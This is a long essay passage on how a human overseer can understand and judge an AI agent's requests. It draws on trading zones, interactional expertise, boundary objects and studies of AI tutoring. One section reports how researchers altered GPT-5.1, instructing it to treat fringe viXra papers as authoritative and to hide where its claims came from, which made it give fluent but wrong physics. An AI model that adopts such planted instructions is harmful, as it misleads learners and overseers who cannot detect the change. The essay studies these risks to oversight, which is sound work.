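The physicists proposed that the coefficients of q, q² and q³ are n₁, 8n₂ + n₁ and 27n₃ + n₁, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of curves of degree one, two and three. The first coefficient gives the 2,875 lines. Subtracting 2,875 from the second and dividing by 8 gives n₂ = 609,250, which is also correct. The third gives n₃ = 317,206,375. Further coefficients give the numbers of curves of higher degree, and the physicists offered the mathematicians the count for degree ten within hours.

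Neither group could follow the other's method, but anyone could see that the two numbers were different and that at least one was wrong. Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program, and when they corrected it they got the physicists' number. The words "Not any more!!" follow Morrison's remark in his guide that there unfortunately seemed to be difficulties with n₃.

This agreement was strong evidence because the two methods had so little in common. Two groups that make unrelated mistakes are very unlikely to arrive at the same nine-digit number. An overseer who understands neither of two methods can also compare their results, provided the methods are as independent as Goldman's two experts had to be. But a mismatch would not show her which result to believe. In this case, someone who trusted the side with the higher standards of proof would have wrongly chosen the mathematicians.

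The agreement also left much unexplained. Morrison wrote that mathematicians found the physicists' calculation hard to follow and that the conjecture behind it was still vague. In its simplest form it was false, because some shapes cannot have a partner of the right kind. The physicists had derived their formula for the coefficients only roughly, and they trusted it largely because it kept producing whole numbers, which would be a remarkable coincidence if it were wrong. To find n₃, for instance, they had to divide by 27, and nothing they knew guaranteed a whole number. Morrison compared this with earlier numerical coincidences that mathematicians had called "moonshine" until somebody could explain them.

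Proving the physicists' statement about these curves took several years. Alexander Givental did so in 1996, according to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024). Mathematicians also had to decide what the numbers counted. *Mirror symmetry* (2015) describes them as "virtual" numbers of curves, which follow from a general definition and need not come from counting curves one by one. To physicists, the same numbers describe quantum corrections to the behaviour of strings.

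The agreement did not show that string theory describes the physical world either, because both sides had calculated a mathematical quantity. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (Rickles, 2010) argues that such successes give physicists a reason to pursue the theory despite the lack of direct experimental evidence. The argument is reasonable, but someone who knew only that the two numbers matched could not have judged it.

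The shared number did give both groups a reason to learn more. Mathematicians wanted the easy route to results that had taken them decades, and physicists wanted to understand the spaces in which their strings would move. They began to write papers and hold conferences together, and within a few years they were discussing how to train students who could move between the two fields.

### Objections to the idea of trade

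Critics object that trade between cultures requires separate cultures, and that no science is pure. Galison agrees that no science is pure. Classical physics grew out of mathematics, craft and philosophy. But he thinks a community needs only to change slowly enough for people to recognize it, as they recognize a university that began as a seminary. He also accepts that the idea of a trading zone doesn't always apply. In Galileo's time physics had no separate groups of theorists and experimenters, and even in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin was not clearly one or the other. This limit is sensible, because without it any conversation between two people would count as a trading zone.

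Other critics suspect that the idea brings in the assumptions of market economics, as if scientists were all trying to make a profit. Galison replies that money and profit are only one way to organize exchange. Parents give to their children without expecting the same in return, and one anthropologist found a peasant community in Panama that could hardly make sense of profit. The baptized peso shows that people who use the same money can think about it differently. The reply works because Galison's argument depends on people attaching different meanings to what they exchange, not on why they exchange it.

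A harder objection to answer is that trade seems to assume equals who are free to refuse. Galison points to the radar laboratory, where the physicists had far more prestige and controlled the programme, but the engineers still changed how physicists thought. Some linguists have found a similar pattern in pidgins, where the dominant group supplies the words and the subordinate group supplies much of the grammar. These cases show that the weaker side can influence the stronger, but not that it had much choice. Police Motu, for example, spread partly through prisons. Galison also allows that a side with all the power might simply impose its own practices, leaving no trade to study. Collins, Evans and their colleague Michael Gorman later made coercion one of their main criteria for distinguishing trading zones from one another.

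Another criticism is that scientists are not much like trading tribes. Tribes that share a history, tools and customs can hardly be very different from each other, while tribes that share none of these do not resemble groups of scientists, who have all been through university and picked up many of the same habits there. The mathematicians and string theorists could not follow each other's methods, but both groups knew what it meant to calculate a number and took it for granted that two different answers could not both be right.

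In *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*, the anthropologist Zeitlyn (2026) thinks the comparison holds well enough to be useful in anthropology itself. He considers reports of silent trade, in which two groups never meet. One group leaves its goods in a neutral place, the other puts its goods beside them, and they adjust the piles until each is willing to take the other's. Trade can hardly involve less contact, but Zeitlyn accepts that even here both groups must share some idea of exchange.

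The critics are therefore right that Galison's cases do not show people cooperating across a complete gap in understanding. The physicists' common education helped them cooperate, and an overseer would have to ask how much of that education she shares. But most of his argument still holds, because people with a similar education can mean very different things by "mass" or ψ.

### What thin agreement hides

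People in a trading zone can cooperate because they leave so much out, but these omissions are also the main danger. An equivalent circuit correctly describes what goes into a section of pipe and what comes out, but an engineer could not use it to find out what was happening inside. Readers of Bjorken and Drell's first volume could not tell from its rules why those rules worked. Galison accepts that successful coordination between groups does not guarantee that they are getting closer to the truth.

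In the physics cases, people could discover when something important was missing. A radar set either found aircraft or failed to, experimenters could compare their calculations with their data, and the two counts of curves were plainly different. Without such a check, a misunderstanding can last a long time. Zeitlyn describes the Portuguese and Chinese inhabitants of Macao, who dealt with one another for centuries while disagreeing about matters as basic as whether handing over a child for money was slavery and what made someone a child's parent. Each side thought it knew what was going on, and because the dealings continued, neither had to find out what the other meant.

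An overseer and an agent could easily agree in this way that a change to a hospital's records is "reversible". The agent might mean that it can restore yesterday's database, and the overseer might think it means that nobody will be harmed if the change goes wrong. They could use the word for months without trouble, until a nurse gave someone the wrong dose before the agent had restored the old records.

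## How trading zones differ, and which of them need fluent people

Someone who knew both the hospital's wards and its databases might have asked what "reversible" meant before a nurse gave the wrong dose. Some trading zones depend on such people, and others don't. In 2007 Collins, Evans and Gorman proposed a way to distinguish types of trading zone, because other writers were applying the term to almost any partnership between disciplines.

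### Four kinds of trading zone

Collins, Evans and Gorman asked whether the groups cooperate or one coerces the other, and whether their cultures merge or stay apart. The answers give four kinds of trading zone:

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups cooperate** | Inter-language | Fractionated |
| **One group coerces the other** | Subversive | Enforced |

Rosbach (2010) discusses their examples, including biochemistry, in *Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone*. Biochemistry came out of an inter-language trading zone, in which biologists and chemists cooperated until they had a common language and eventually their own field.

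In a subversive trading zone, one side's way of doing things gradually replaces the alternatives until it seems the normal choice. The examples are Microsoft's Windows and VHS video recorders. Nobody ordered people to buy them, but people had little choice once most alternatives had gone.

An enforced trading zone is more openly coercive. The slaves who rowed a Roman galley received food, water and their lives in return for their labour. They learned only enough of their masters' language to follow simple orders. The masters kept their own expertise to themselves and had no interest in what the slaves knew. Galison doubts that domination is ever this complete, because the culture of enslaved people reshaped even slaveholding societies.

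In a fractionated trading zone, the groups cooperate but remain different. Collins, Evans and Gorman divide these zones into two types, according to whether the groups coordinate through a boundary object or through people with interactional expertise.

### Objects in place of fluency

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer introduced the idea of boundary objects in a 1989 study of a California zoology museum. Amateur collectors supplied the museum with specimens, which professionals in different fields used for their own purposes. As *Boundary Objects* explains, a boundary object must be flexible enough for each group to adapt to its needs, but stable enough for everyone to recognize it as the same thing. Specimens, field notes, standardized forms and the state of California all met this description. A collector could fill in a form correctly without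 knowing which theory a zoologist would use it to test.

A boundary object such as a form is easy to use but limited, because it lacks the rules for combining parts that Galison finds in contact languages. People can fill in the form's boxes, but they can't combine them to ask something its designer did not think of.

In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star later objected that many people who used the idea had kept only the part about groups interpreting the same object differently. The original idea also required that the object suit the groups' information needs and ways of working, and that people move back and forth between a loose shared version and more exact versions for their own use. The word "reversible" on the hospital's request form is only a loose shared version. The agent would also need an exact version specifying which backup it could restore and how quickly, and the overseer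 would need one specifying which wards could manage without current records and for how long. They would then have to compare the two.

### People who stand between groups

Ribeiro (2007), in *The role of interactional expertise in interpreting*, found that the interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to Brazil could detect problems in what the engineers said as well as in how they said it. They often kept these problems from doing much harm. An interpreter who knew only Japanese and Portuguese would have translated an engineer's mistake without noticing it.

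An overseer with no time to become fluent could use an interpreter of this kind, but she would then depend on the interpreter's judgement almost as much as she now depends on the agent's. An interpreter who smooths over a misunderstanding may also hide a disagreement the overseer needed to know about.

Partial fluency can be enough for a single project. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes how Gorman, a psychologist, helped supervise a materials science student over parts of two years. He learned enough to suggest which experiments she should do and why, though he could not have done any of them. His fluency covered only this project, and the chapter puts it well below Collins's.

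The project also had a small jargon. Gorman, the student and her other supervisor all liked hiking, so they called the world's large problems distant mountains, and her project a bridge over a stream on the way to one. The other supervisor said the distant goal had kept him working on a difficult problem he would otherwise have dropped, and the work led to a patent application. This is the participants' own account of a success, but it shows people using interactional expertise and a trading zone together.

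Shannon Conley, a political scientist who spent three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver, had a harder start. The scientists suspected her of looking for misconduct, and she could not find their jargon explained online. She gained their trust partly by learning to copy DNA with a standard laboratory technique, which she later taught to a student from another laboratory. By then she had some practical skill as well as some of the language, so her case doesn't show what conversation alone would have achieved.

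Galison and Collins disagree about what a fluent outsider learns. To Galison, interactional expertise is the ability to speak a simplified version of a field's language, like the one physicists use with engineers. If so, a fluent outsider speaks a very good pidgin, and interactional expertise and trading zones are more alike than they seem. Collins's argument with Barry Barish about noise fits Galison's view in one respect, because neither of them needed equations. But Collins also noticed what Barish's simplified argument had left out, which someone who knew only the rules of a pidgin could not have done.

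### What fluency leaves unsettled

In *Interdisciplinary Projects as an Expert-Network*, Stephens and Stephens studied a project in which biologists, physicists and engineers worked together for four years to track stem cells inside the body. One of them had led the project, and the other was a social scientist who did 29 interviews with its members. The biologists gave the physicists cells for a new type of microscope and explained what a biologist would find useful to see, but no biologist altered the microscope and no physicist grew cells.

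This bridge was narrow. Members struggled to share knowledge across disciplines, especially tacit knowledge, and their common language was mostly simplified versions of each specialist's terms. They also wondered how much of one another's work they needed to understand, and when they could stop learning. A busy overseer could sensibly ask the same, but the answer is hard to find from outside a field because she can't easily tell which parts of it she can safely ignore.

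Fluent people can also have different goals. Rosbach studied a group in Virginia that built software for infectious disease research. Its bioinformaticians worked between the biologists and the computer scientists, and some had trained first in biology and others in computing. Yet the main tension was between members from industry, who wanted to make useful tools, and members from universities, who valued research and publications more. They agreed on common aims only after long negotiation and some failed attempts.

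### Moving from one kind to another

Collins, Evans and Gorman point out that one trading zone can contain others and that a collaboration can change from one kind of zone to another. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* (2012) summarizes the path they consider common, in which groups with different languages begin to cooperate, some members become fluent in each other's fields, and the differences gradually shrink until the groups share a language. The chapter objects that this account describes the stages without explaining how people work out the details of their cooperation, such as how they agree on changes to a concept that both fields use.

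The changes vary in speed and direction. Jenkins, who studied a device that keeps turtles out of shrimp nets, found that trading zones often change abruptly. In a passage that Rosbach quotes, she adds that the change takes longer when it depends on interactional expertise, because people have to learn a language and get to know one another.

A dispute about fishing gear in the north-eastern United States shows how a collaboration can advance and then collapse. Since 1963, government scientists had monitored fish stocks by towing a net behind a research ship. Fishers complained for years that the net was out of date and missed fish. The scientists had authority over the survey, but the fishers knew more about nets.

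In 2002 the government admitted that its staff had mismeasured the cables that pulled the net, an error that a fisher had noticed and reported long before. Politicians pressed the scientists to listen, and for about three months this was an enforced trading zone, with the scientists as the reluctant side. Two reviews later concluded that the error had not affected the results, but the scientists' director accepted that the fishing industry should be more involved in future.

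The government then set up a panel to help design a net for a new ship. The fishers on it could contribute to discussions of fish stocks, though they could not have done the calculations, and the scientists knew enough about gear to discuss it with the fishers. The fishers even accepted that a survey net should not be designed to catch as many fish as possible. The panel combined both forms of fractionated trading zone, because the net was a boundary object and the members were fluent enough to argue about its design.

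In late 2005 the scientists decided to test a modified net that the panel had not designed. The fishers predicted it would not open high enough. A trial two months later proved them right, and the scientists abandoned the net. But in 2008 the scientists chose new doors, the heavy boards that hold a net open, without discussing that model with the panel. Most of the panel's fishing industry members left in protest. The chairman said the doors might be perfect for the job, but nobody had shown him the data.

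The scientists believed that they had followed the panel's advice, and the panel had always been advisory. The two sides could still understand each other well. Fluency may have made the quarrel worse, because fishers who could follow the data now expected to see it.

### What each bridge demands

An overseer who has to choose between becoming fluent and agreeing on a contact language or a boundary object would be choosing between quite different costs:

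| | Interactional expertise | Contact language or boundary object |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | Years of conversation | Days to learn a simple one, but longer to design it |
| Questions covered | Most of what practitioners discuss, including new problems | One task, and mainly what the designers foresaw |
| Who must learn | The overseer, while practitioners give their time | Everyone who uses it, though each learns little |
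| When the field changes | She has to stay in contact with practitioners | Someone has to notice and revise the terms |
| When she leaves | Her successor starts again | Her successor can learn it quickly |

A change in the field may be the most serious problem for a shared form, because nothing in the form shows that it is out of date. People can keep filling in the same boxes after the agent has started working in a way that makes the answers meaningless. A fluent person who has lost touch may at least notice that she no longer follows the conversation, as Collins did when he read the emails about LIGO's first signal.

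The two bridges also work well together. Engineers could use Julian Schwinger's equivalent circuits without needing his physics, but he had to spend a long time among engineers before he could design circuits they could use. Similarly, one person fluent in both databases and hospital work could write a form for many overseers, who could call on her when a request didn't fit it. Not everyone who uses a boundary object needs to be fluent, but somebody probably does in order to design it well and recognize when it has stopped working.

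### Authority on one side, knowledge on the other

The overseer and the agent do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Their ways of working stay separate, at least at first, so their trading zone seems to be either fractionated or enforced. But in an enforced trading zone, as Collins, Evans and Gorman describe it, the group in control also has the expertise, which it keeps closed to the other group. Here the overseer has the formal authority, but the agent has most of the knowledge.

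If she relies on her authority alone, she will treat the agent much as the government scientists treated the fisher who reported the cables. She may reject good requests and ignore accurate warnings. The fishers could complain to politicians and eventually resign, which made the failure obvious. But an agent would normally carry on with its next task, so she might never learn what harm her refusals had done.

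The opposite can happen without anyone coercing her. If she can't find any objections to the agent's proposals, she will approve them all, and her authority will be only formal. The agent's expertise will then be as inaccessible to her as the masters' was to the galley slaves.

She might also slowly adopt the agent's terms and its idea of what makes a good change, as in a subversive trading zone. This would be harder to notice, because she and the agent would agree more often and communicate more easily, which could feel to her like becoming fluent.

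A fractionated trading zone is the best of the four for the overseer, because she can cooperate with the agent and still judge its work by the hospital's needs. She can also offer knowledge of her own in return for the agent's. The government scientists knew less about nets than the fishers did, but they knew that the fishing had to be done the same way every time for the survey's results to be comparable. Similarly, the overseer may know that the wards cannot lose access to their records during a shift handover.

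For this to work, the agent has to show her the evidence behind a request, and she has to explain a refusal well enough for it to propose something better. If they still disagree, she can sometimes use her authority to order a test, as long as it can run on a copy of the records. The scientists and fishers had not been able to settle their disagreement by talking, but the trial of the modified net settled it in a few weeks.

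## Could an overseer become fluent in an AI agent's field?

The hospital's overseer already knows the wards. If she also became fluent in databases, she could design the request form herself and question the requests that did not fit it. Four things would have to be true for her to manage this:

1. People do the agent's kind of work and talk about it with one another, so there is a practice language to learn.
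2. Those people are willing to talk to her.
3. She becomes fluent soon enough for it to be useful.
4. She can keep up as the field changes.

Whether an overseer can become fluent depends largely on whether people still practise the field. Engineers looked after hospital databases long before agents did, and an overseer can still talk to some of them. In parts of mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond every human practitioner, and at first she might have only the system itself to ask.

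### Getting into the conversation

Gravitational-wave physicists talked physics with Collins over coffee, lunch and dinner for years, but one sociologist took up little of any one physicist's time. Overseers would be harder to accommodate. If every organization with a database agent sent someone to learn from database engineers, the engineers could spend much of their week teaching.

Open-source software projects already have a problem of this kind. Google Summer of Code pairs newcomers with mentors in these projects, and some newcomers later become mentors themselves. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read mentors' mailing-list discussions about AI and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding from the code they submitted and how they explained it. Now that AI can write both, mentors learn much less from either.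 One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply. Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant did not know how to use the basic tools of the job. Mentors spent more of their time checking, and one organization left the programme because it could not handle the work.

The researchers interviewed no newcomers, and one mentor thought AI helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions. But practitioners who have had these experiences will probably be warier of strangers who sound knowledgeable. An overseer would do well to arrive with questions of her own and something to offer in return, such as an account of what nurses do when the records are slow.

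### Ten years to learn

From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, Collins spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He often took more than half a dozen flights a year to see them. He also started with some knowledge of the field, having done 22 interviews about it in the 1970s.

Collins had spent ten years with the physicists before he passed as one of them in a test, and few employers would give an overseer that long. But he was already having technical conversations with them by the late 1990s, after only a few years, and an overseer might need no more fluency than that.

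An overseer could also aim at a narrower subject. When Collins wrote a book about LIGO's first detection, he had forgotten much of how the instruments worked. This did little harm, because the book was about how physicists confirm a signal, which he had studied closely for an earlier book. An overseer who handles a few types of request could specialize in the same way. Gorman learned enough to help supervise one materials science project over parts of two years, so a year or two of regular conversation may be a reasonable guess for how long a narrow subject would take, though nobody has measured it.

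Conversation with specialists seems to matter more than the number of years spent around a field. In the 2015 test, the best of the physicists from other fields had gone to seminars on gravitational waves for years and still scored much lower than the specialists.

An agent may also move between fields faster than any person can follow. If it works on databases in the morning and network security in the afternoon, an overseer who has become fluent in databases can question only half of what it does.

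### Losing touch without noticing

Collins's mistake about gravity gradients illustrates how fluency decays. The 2015 test included a question about what kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Matter moving near a detector slightly changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, a disturbance physicists call a gravity gradient. Collins believed that wind was the main cause, because it changes the density of the air, and that a detector would avoid most of the problem at a shallow depth. The physicists' answers did not fit this, so he concluded that they were all wrong.

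After many enquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. A review article from 2000 gave tides and the weather as the causes. By 2011, physicists thought that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground caused by seismic waves. A detector would have to be much deeper to escape them, and few physicists were considering this because they had other ways to compensate.

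Collins noticed that he had lost touch when he read the emails about LIGO's first signal, because so many of the names were new to him. But he felt sure of himself on gravity gradients and had no warning that his knowledge of them was out of date. An overseer in his position might refuse a sound request with complete confidence.

Collins still knew some of the physicists well enough to judge what they said. In late September 2015, a physicist told him that one colleague's doubtful claim would be hard to settle because the colleague was clever, self-confident and too well respected to dismiss. Collins knew the man and understood the difficulty at once.

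An overseer has less to keep track of if all the requests she receives come from one agent. But companies often replace their models, and what she has learned about one model's habits may not apply to the next.

### If the practitioners leave

The physicists took about a decade to change their minds about gravity gradients. Mathematics changed much faster in 2026. In May an AI model settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. In October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

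That autumn, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

The three organizers, mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, do not present the survey as rigorous research. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. People who say they are less likely to stay may stay anyway. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, which could have changed their minds.

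Still, the people now thinking of leaving are the ones who would be discussing mathematics with outsiders in twenty years. If a practice language depends on practitioners, as Collins and Evans argue, an overseer could not stay fluent for long without them.

Conversation may suffer even before anyone leaves. Some respondents told Brandenberger and colleagues that they had become reluctant to share unfinished work in case someone used AI to finish it first. One described a visitor who heard about a research group's unsolved problem and sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Another said that papers could no longer mention open problems or future directions. Outsiders especially need to hear experts discuss unfinished work and open problems, because little of that discussion has reached print.

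Other respondents were more hopeful. One thought that the social side of mathematics might grow as problem-solving became less important, and others hoped that universities would value teaching and clear explanation more. This would help an overseer, who needs people with time to explain things. But another respondent doubted that anyone would pay for teaching and explanation on a large scale. Mathematicians who explained AI proofs but proved nothing themselves would also be in much the same position as Collins, because they would be fluent in work that they don't do.

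### Results that nobody can explain

One mathematician in the survey needed to understand an AI-written paper to make progress on a closely related project, but could not understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could clarify it much, and the project had been stuck for several weeks. An overseer with no training in mathematics would have been unlikely to do better.

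Another respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can check that every plank is solid and still not know why the bridge had to be built there. The respondent added that mathematicians have always relied on some proofs they could not have worked out themselves, but they could usually ask someone who had made the journey on foot.

A field can remain open to outsiders even after an AI system surpasses its practitioners. If the system writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, for example, specialists can study and discuss it, and an outsider can learn from them. But specialists can take months to absorb the ideas behind a proof, and an overseer who has to approve a step this afternoon cannot wait that long. If the system relies on concepts of its own, specialists don't yet have words for them, so someone would first have to develop a shared language.

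### What language models have not heard

An agent could teach the overseer its own field, since it has read far more than any engineer and is always available. But Collins and Thorne doubt that language models know a science the way its practitioners do. Scientists first discuss new ideas aloud, in small groups of people who know one another. Many ideas fail at this stage, and those that survive enter the agreed literature only later. Language models learn from what people have written, so Collins and Thorne expect them to be reliable on settled questions and weak on the newest research. If this is right, an overseer taught by an agent would gain something closer to primary source knowledge than to fluency, even if the teaching felt like conversation.

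Collins and Thorne also made a broader claim that is now outdated. They wrote that language models could match doctoral students at reviewing literature but not at original thought, and would fail when someone asked a new kind of question. In April 2025 they tested 20 models on a well-known puzzle in which a game-show contestant chooses between three boxes that hold a car and two goats, but they changed it so that the players had survived an apocalypse. All the models advised the contestant on how to win the car, while all ten people whose answers the researchers analysed considered that a goat might now be worth more.

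A year later AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the claim about original thought no longer holds. Collins and Thorne did allow that computers might contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Someone could count mathematics as hypernormal because its rules of proof are fixed. But Collins and Thorne say that only time and resources limit such work, not the need for creativity, and that description fits the problems AI solved in 2026 poorly.

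Their claim about speech is separate, because a system can prove a theorem without knowing whose work mathematicians trust or which results they no longer care about. But this claim depends on what models have had access to, which can change. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as he did. They also warn against letting models learn from speech in general, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions and nobody would control what the models heard. A hospital's agent might be able to read the engineers' messages and meeting transcripts, and could then know more of the local conversation than the overseer does.

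Some tacit knowledge also leaves traces in records of what experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o 320 short exchanges between pupils and mathematics tutors, with replies from both novice and expert tutors. They asked it to write out the steps that experts follow when a pupil makes a mistake. They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave some of them guidance, and compared their replies to pupils with those of experts, on a scale from 0 to 10:

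| Guidance for the novices | How far experts scored above them |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps that the model drew from the exchanges | −0.09 |

The model devoted separate steps to encouragement, such as acknowledging a pupil's effort before correcting the mistake. The steps based on interviews mentioned encouragement only as one of several options. Novices with the model's guidance wrote more caring replies than those with the experts' own account, but the difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o also did the scoring, though the researchers report consistent results with other models. Encouraging a pupil is very different from knowing which physicists to believe, but the experiment suggests that a model can, without hearing experts talk, pick up some of what they fail to stress in their own accounts.

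Experts are also writing down more of what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. The developers had learned new skills with AI and had put their own tacit knowledge into words so that AI could use it. An overseer could also read these instructions, which may include things the developers would never have thought to write down for a colleague.

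### Taught from the wrong papers

An overseer who learns a field from a model cannot easily tell whether it is teaching the field as practitioners know it. Collins and colleagues showed this in November 2025 with two altered versions of GPT-5.1. One answered questions about gravitational waves, while the other dealt with the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure this number but cannot yet explain it.

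For each subject, the researchers spent about ten hours choosing ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. They uploaded the papers to the model, without retraining it, and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. This last stage took a few hours.

They then asked the altered and standard versions 11 questions, and two physicists marked every answer out of ten for correctness. The standard version scored between 6 and 10, and the altered versions between 0 and 2. The physicists had chosen the papers and written the questions, so they probably knew which version they were marking, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

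The wrong answers were fluent and detailed. When asked whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant, the altered version answered yes and listed ten explanations with names and dates, as a review article might. The version for gravitational waves answered that LIGO had detected real signals, but described them as waves in a field or in the vacuum instead of ripples in spacetime.

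Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that lay readers would notice anything wrong, but they did not test any lay readers. Their evidence is that those of them who were not physicists could not have told the difference without help. This is easy to believe about the fine-structure constant, but Collins was one of the non-physicists and had twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. It would be surprising if he missed an answer that denied the waves were ripples in spacetime. If he would have noticed, fluency protects people from a bad teacher, but only after they have become fluent.

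Nobody is likely to come across these two versions by accident. But an overseer should worry that they were so easy to make and that a user would see no sign of the change. A hospital could do something similar by mistake if it gave its agent outdated manuals to treat as authoritative.

Unaltered models can also mislead a beginner. Collins asked several to write up an imaginary LIGO discovery, in which a black hole 1,000 times the Sun's mass merged with a neutron star ten times the Sun's mass. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two of the responses mentioned this. None mentioned that the signal from such a heavy pair would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Newer models might well do better, but Collins could think of such a test because he already knew the field. A learner who can't do the same has no way to discover where the model is weak.

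### Lessons from an AI tutor

AI tutors can teach well-established subjects about as well as people can. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the Graduate Record Examination, a general admissions test for graduate school. An hour with an AI tutor raised scores by about six percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos. Expert human tutors raised scores by about half a point more than the AI tutors did.

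It seems to help if people who know the learners design the AI tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a three-semester trial with 7,200 students, in which university instructors built AI tools for their own courses. The students learned more, as measured by supervised, in-person exams. In some earlier studies, students had done worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools. A hospital's database engineers could design an AI tutor for the hospital's overseers, which would take the engineers less time than teaching each overseer themselves.

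An overseer's task is closer to learning an unfamiliar technical subject. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it, some with access to AI and some without. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, those who had been allowed AI scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later their lead was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Students who had asked AI to explain things did better on the tests than the few who had mainly let it write their essays.

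Across 14 other experiments, the average benefit of AI was 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up seven or eight places. Contractor and Reyes also describe two studies of professionals. In one, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In the other, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse in a later test without AI. An overseer new to databases is probably more like the junior lawyers and the developers than the senior lawyers.

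*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) suggests a reason for such results. People learn partly through effort, so an assistant that takes over the effort may also take away the learning. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey found that each time they asked AI to explain an argument instead of struggling with it, the next one was harder to work out alone. Another said that they now understood papers much faster, because they could usually get an answer without waiting to see their supervisor. The same overseer could easily experience both effects, understanding an agent's current request sooner but becoming less able to question later ones.

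A clear explanation can also make people feel that they know more than they do. Collins and Evans note that readers of Collins's own book on gravitational waves might feel that they knew as much as he did. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, at least, AI did not have this effect. Students who could use AI learned more than those who could not, but the two groups rated their own knowledge about the same.

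These trials measured how students performed on tests and essays, but not whether they could discuss a field competently with its practitioners. Even for ordinary learning, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, found little evidence on whether what people learn from AI tutors lasts or carries over to new problems. An overseer needs it to do both, because the requests that most need her judgement are often unfamiliar.

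### Learning from the agent she has to judge

The hospital's own agent would be the most convenient tutor because it knows the system she has to make decisions about. But she would then learn to see the field as the agent does. If it wrongly assumed that a certain kind of backup always works, she would pick up that assumption and find its requests convincing because of it. Her approval would add little, like the support of Goldman's second expert who only repeats what the first one says.

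A different model would be a safer teacher, although models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes. She could use it for the vocabulary and standard problems, which Goddiksen thought students could learn without spending time with leading practitioners. She could keep her time with the engineers for what they seldom write down, such as which advice is out of date, which suppliers exaggerate and what nearly went wrong last year.

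She would also need to test whether she had become fluent. An engineer could write questions about real requests, mix her answers with those of other engineers, and ask colleagues to mark them, as the physicists did for Collins. Repeating this test every year might reveal her own version of the mistake about gravity gradients. Where AI systems have surpassed every practitioner, no engineer or mathematician could mark the hardest questions. Another AI system might be able to, but she could judge its marks no better than she can judge the agent's requests.

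## Shared languages between people and AI systems

An overseer who has no practitioners to learn from might still develop a contact language with the AI system. Physicists and engineers at the radar laboratory developed one without becoming experts in each other's fields. Researchers have tried at least three ways to do this with AI systems: extracting concepts from a model and teaching them to people, training models to respond to new words, and having models write formal statements that a computer can check. An overseer who relied on any of these would need to know what it leaves out and who could tell when it was wrong.

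### Lessons from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It never studied human games, so it may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Inside AlphaZero, a neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that they could score how strongly any position showed it. They found their concepts in four steps:

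1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version could expect to score about 68% against the weaker one, so these positions probably called for something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for the simplest direction, v, that separated the two at every step, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the preferred and rejected lines. For plans that worked by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
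3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, then tested it on positions it had not seen. They dropped 97.6% of the candidates at this stage.
4. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately, which removed another 27.1%.

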